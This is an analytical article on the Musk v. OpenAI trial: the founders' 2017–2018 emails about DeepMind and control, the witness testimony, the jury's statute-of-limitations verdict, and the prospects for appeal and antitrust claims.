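Sutskever and Brockman's email of 20 September 2017, which warned of an "AGI dictatorship", was OpenAI's best evidence that the founders had quarrelled over control. OPB reports that Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI. Musk's side could present his reply as that of a donor refusing to pay for someone else's start-up, since he told the two men either to leave and do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit.

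OpenAI's reading of the emails leaves out how close Brockman and Sutskever had come to accepting Musk's terms, partly for the money. Musk doesn't mention in his that he had just registered the for-profit himself, or that he insisted on keeping OpenAI a nonprofit only after the two men objected to his control of the new company.

Musk's email of 31 January 2018, in which he described OpenAI as being on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", is more ambiguous. According to OpenAI's January 2026 post, he had congratulated the founders on a successful fundraise in the middle of that month, agreed that they should raise $10 billion by selling a digital currency through a for-profit subsidiary, and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. Google can't have pulled far ahead in the two weeks or so before he called failure certain, so the change probably had more to do with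 Musk than with DeepMind. But OpenAI quotes no message from him to support this account, and it admits that the founders had also lost enthusiasm for the currency plan.

Musk's defenders can read the same email as a warning that the charity was failing at its purpose. OpenAI's summary of the exchange leaves out one of the two paths he named, which was to expand OpenAI with far larger donations and a stronger board. But Musk's side has to explain his note the next morning, in which he called Tesla, a for-profit company he ran, "the only path".

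In the email of 26 December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of relevance without dramatic change and told it to find "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI used this to show that he knew what the work would cost. In its 2026 post, OpenAI restored a condition by saying he gave it no chance "without" billions of dollars, but it still linked the estimate to his departure.

OpenAI had told Musk how it meant to raise the money, which makes one answer he could give less convincing, that he had named a sum and said nothing about giving investors a share of the profits. Savitt showed him a 2018 email with a term sheet for raising $10 billion, which outlined the proposed corporate structure. Musk said he "did not read the fine print", and Savitt replied, "It's a four-page document," according to SFist (2026), which cites CNN.

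### The rivalry on the witness stand

Musk testified that nobody hoping to profit from AI should control it, because otherwise it might end up "killing us all". Axios reports that he later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is a for-profit. He didn't hold this view in 2018 either, when he hoped that Tesla's cash flow would keep Google in check.

Brockman testified that at a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman, the first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a copy of an article from The Verge, reports this testimony. It also quotes a 2016 email in which Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming". He wrote that DeepMind was "playing the Super Bowl" while OpenAI was "playing the Puppy Bowl", a television programme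 in which puppies play in a model stadium.

This testimony didn't clearly favour either side. OpenAI explained the 2024 lawsuit as Musk going after a competitor, which is plausible given his fixation on another competitor in 2015. But Musk was alarmed about Hassabis before he had given OpenAI any money, and long before he owned an AI company that could profit from the alarm. That supports his claim that he funded OpenAI as a counterweight because he was afraid.

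Altman testified mostly about Musk rather than Google. He said that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI by launching xAI and trying to hire OpenAI's staff. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he cited Musk's push for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla as evidence that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI as well as control it. Zilis's reported testimony focused more on Tesla than Google. She told the jury that Musk had wanted OpenAI as a Tesla subsidiary, so by her account he wanted in 2018 to counter DeepMind with a company of his own.

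Sutskever's history with Google helped both sides. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, he had turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, about three times what OpenAI reportedly paid him in 2016. This suggests that the nonprofit's mission mattered a lot to the researcher Musk most wanted. But Sutskever also revealed that his stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm is now worth about $7 billion. Brockman's is worth around $30 billion. Musk had these fortunes in mind when he complained of unjust enrichment.

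In pre-trial testimony quoted by PC Gamer, Nadella said that Microsoft had also followed DeepMind's work, because neural networks were showing promise in fields such as language translation, and was "waiting to see how we could also participate". Google's lead therefore gave both OpenAI and Microsoft a reason to agree to Microsoft's investment. Nadella told the jury that Musk had never complained to him that the investments broke any commitment.

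### What the judge allowed about AI risk

Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. When Musk kept returning to threats to humanity, including a comparison with the *Terminator* films, she told him the case wasn't about those threats. "They got it. It's enough," she said of the jurors, according to SFist.

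The judge let Musk call one expert on AI, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He could explain the technology and why people worry about it, but she considered the risk of human extinction outside the scope of the trial. Russell was in some ways an odd witness for Musk, because he fears an arms race to build AGI, and Musk had spent years urging OpenAI to move faster. In March 2023, the same month Musk incorporated xAI, both men signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

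The limit made legal sense, because a donor's right to see a charity keep its promises doesn't depend on whether the donor is right about the danger. But it left the jurors with little to help them judge whether the founders' fear of DeepMind was reasonable, even though they heard a great deal about that fear, and heard Joshua Achiam's story of being called a jackass for objecting to a race.

### The verdict

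In his closing argument on 14 May, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo concentrated on Altman's honesty. He told the jurors that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". He also compared OpenAI's defence, that its nonprofit still owns a great deal, to a bank robber pointing out how much he left in the vault. Eddy replied that no document and no other witness corroborated Musk. Eddy overstated this, since Brockman had written in his journal that Musk's story "will correctly be" that he wasn't told the truth about the for-profit.

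The jury settled none of this. On 18 May, after about two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day. The American Bazaar gives a different cut-off date for each of the three counts, and they appear to match up like this:

| Claim | Cut-off date | How the date was reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2021 | Three years before the federal suit | Too late |
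| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2022 | Two years before the federal suit | Too late |
| Microsoft's aiding the breach | 14 November 2021 | Three years before the expanded complaint | Failed with the first claim |

In *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) mentions only the three-year limit, but the second date implies that the limit for unjust enrichment was shorter.

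According to Michigan Public (2026), the jury's finding on the main claim means that by August 2021 Musk had noticed the conduct he was suing over, or should have. By then OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company, taken Microsoft's first billion and given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Courthouse News reports that Savitt told the jury Musk waited to sue until xAI was competing with OpenAI. Musk needed the real breach to have come later, perhaps with Microsoft's $10 billion in 2023. His account of a tail that gradually outgrew the dog would have allowed that, but the jurors evidently didn't accept it.

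The DeepMind messages may have hurt Musk most here, as evidence of what he knew and when. In September 2020 he complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. The next month, about ten months before the cut-off, Altman told him that keeping up with DeepMind would take billions from Microsoft, and Musk accused Altman of hypocrisy. Court reports don't identify the documents that persuaded the jurors, but this exchange strongly suggests that Musk already knew what was happening.

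The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, as The Decoder (2026) points out. They didn't decide whether a charitable trust had ever existed or whether Altman and Brockman had breached one, or whether fear of DeepMind, money or a wish for control had motivated any of the founders. Musk was wrong to say afterwards that the only question was when the defendants had stolen a charity, because no one had found that they had. OpenAI also can't cite the verdict as proof that it kept its promises.

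### Appeal and antitrust

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She had told the court there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been ready to dismiss the case immediately.

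Musk's prospects on appeal look poor. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date he learned of OpenAI's plans is a question of fact. The law professor Shubha Ghosh says in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that appeals over time limits succeed only in rare circumstances, since the rule is usually clear. A federal appeal also normally has to wait until the trial judge has resolved every claim, and some of Musk's were still open.

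These were his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, which the judge had left for a possible later phase. Swift and Wilts (2026) report in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that in July he won an order that could lead her to consider them, though she has been sceptical of them. The first phase may also have made the claims harder to win. Swift (2026) writes in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that witnesses spent much of the three weeks describing how fiercely AI companies compete. Musk had based his story on Google's near-monopoly in 2015, but to win on antitrust he would have to show that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed competition in a market that now has several strong rivals, including a company he owns.

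### How outsiders read the emails

Lawyers who commented on the case mostly set the founders' feelings aside. Samuel Brunson, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) before the trial that nonprofits may own profitable subsidiaries, and that without an explicit promise never to create one, it was "hard to see how he [Musk] was defrauded". He doubted that an email with such a promise existed. By that reasoning, even a sincere shared fear of Google would not have been enough to show fraud.

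Prasad Krishnamurthy, who teaches antitrust law at Berkeley, was more interested in motive. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026) he finds OpenAI's need for private capital to compete with Google persuasive "as a matter of textbook economics". He also thinks that if Musk can't own or control OpenAI, he is better off with a pure nonprofit too small to compete. But Krishnamurthy doesn't let OpenAI off either. The only companies rich enough to pay for a challenge to Google are other technology giants, and they have their own reasons to keep the challenger dependent. A laboratory founded to keep AGI out of one company's hands may therefore have to put itself partly in another's. (He is mistaken that antitrust appears nowhere in Musk's complaint.)

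Journalists who read the exhibits were more inclined to believe the fear was real. The Verge describes Musk at the start of 2018 as "seemingly in a full-fledged spiral" over Google and says the panic spread to the people around him. PC Gamer calls the group's interest in Hassabis an obsession and asks whether they distrusted him or simply didn't want Google to control AGI. The emails partly support both explanations. Musk wrote about Hassabis's character and DeepMind's philosophy, while Altman's first proposal was about Google and didn't mention Hassabis.

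Fear and ambition can also appear in the same document. The undated notes that PC Gamer attributes to Altman, but which are more likely Brockman's, mention the race against "Demis" and continue "gotta get there first". Later, the writer wants OpenAI to become "increasingly kings of this industry" and decides that "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad." Someone who wanted only to stop a dictatorship would have no reason to care about being king. But the fear could still be sincere, and someone who thought Google was dangerous could easily have believed that OpenAI's success was good for everyone.

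The rivalry was also about hiring from the beginning. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 so that it could take researchers from Hassabis. Hiring was still a concern in 2023, when Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella that it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon".
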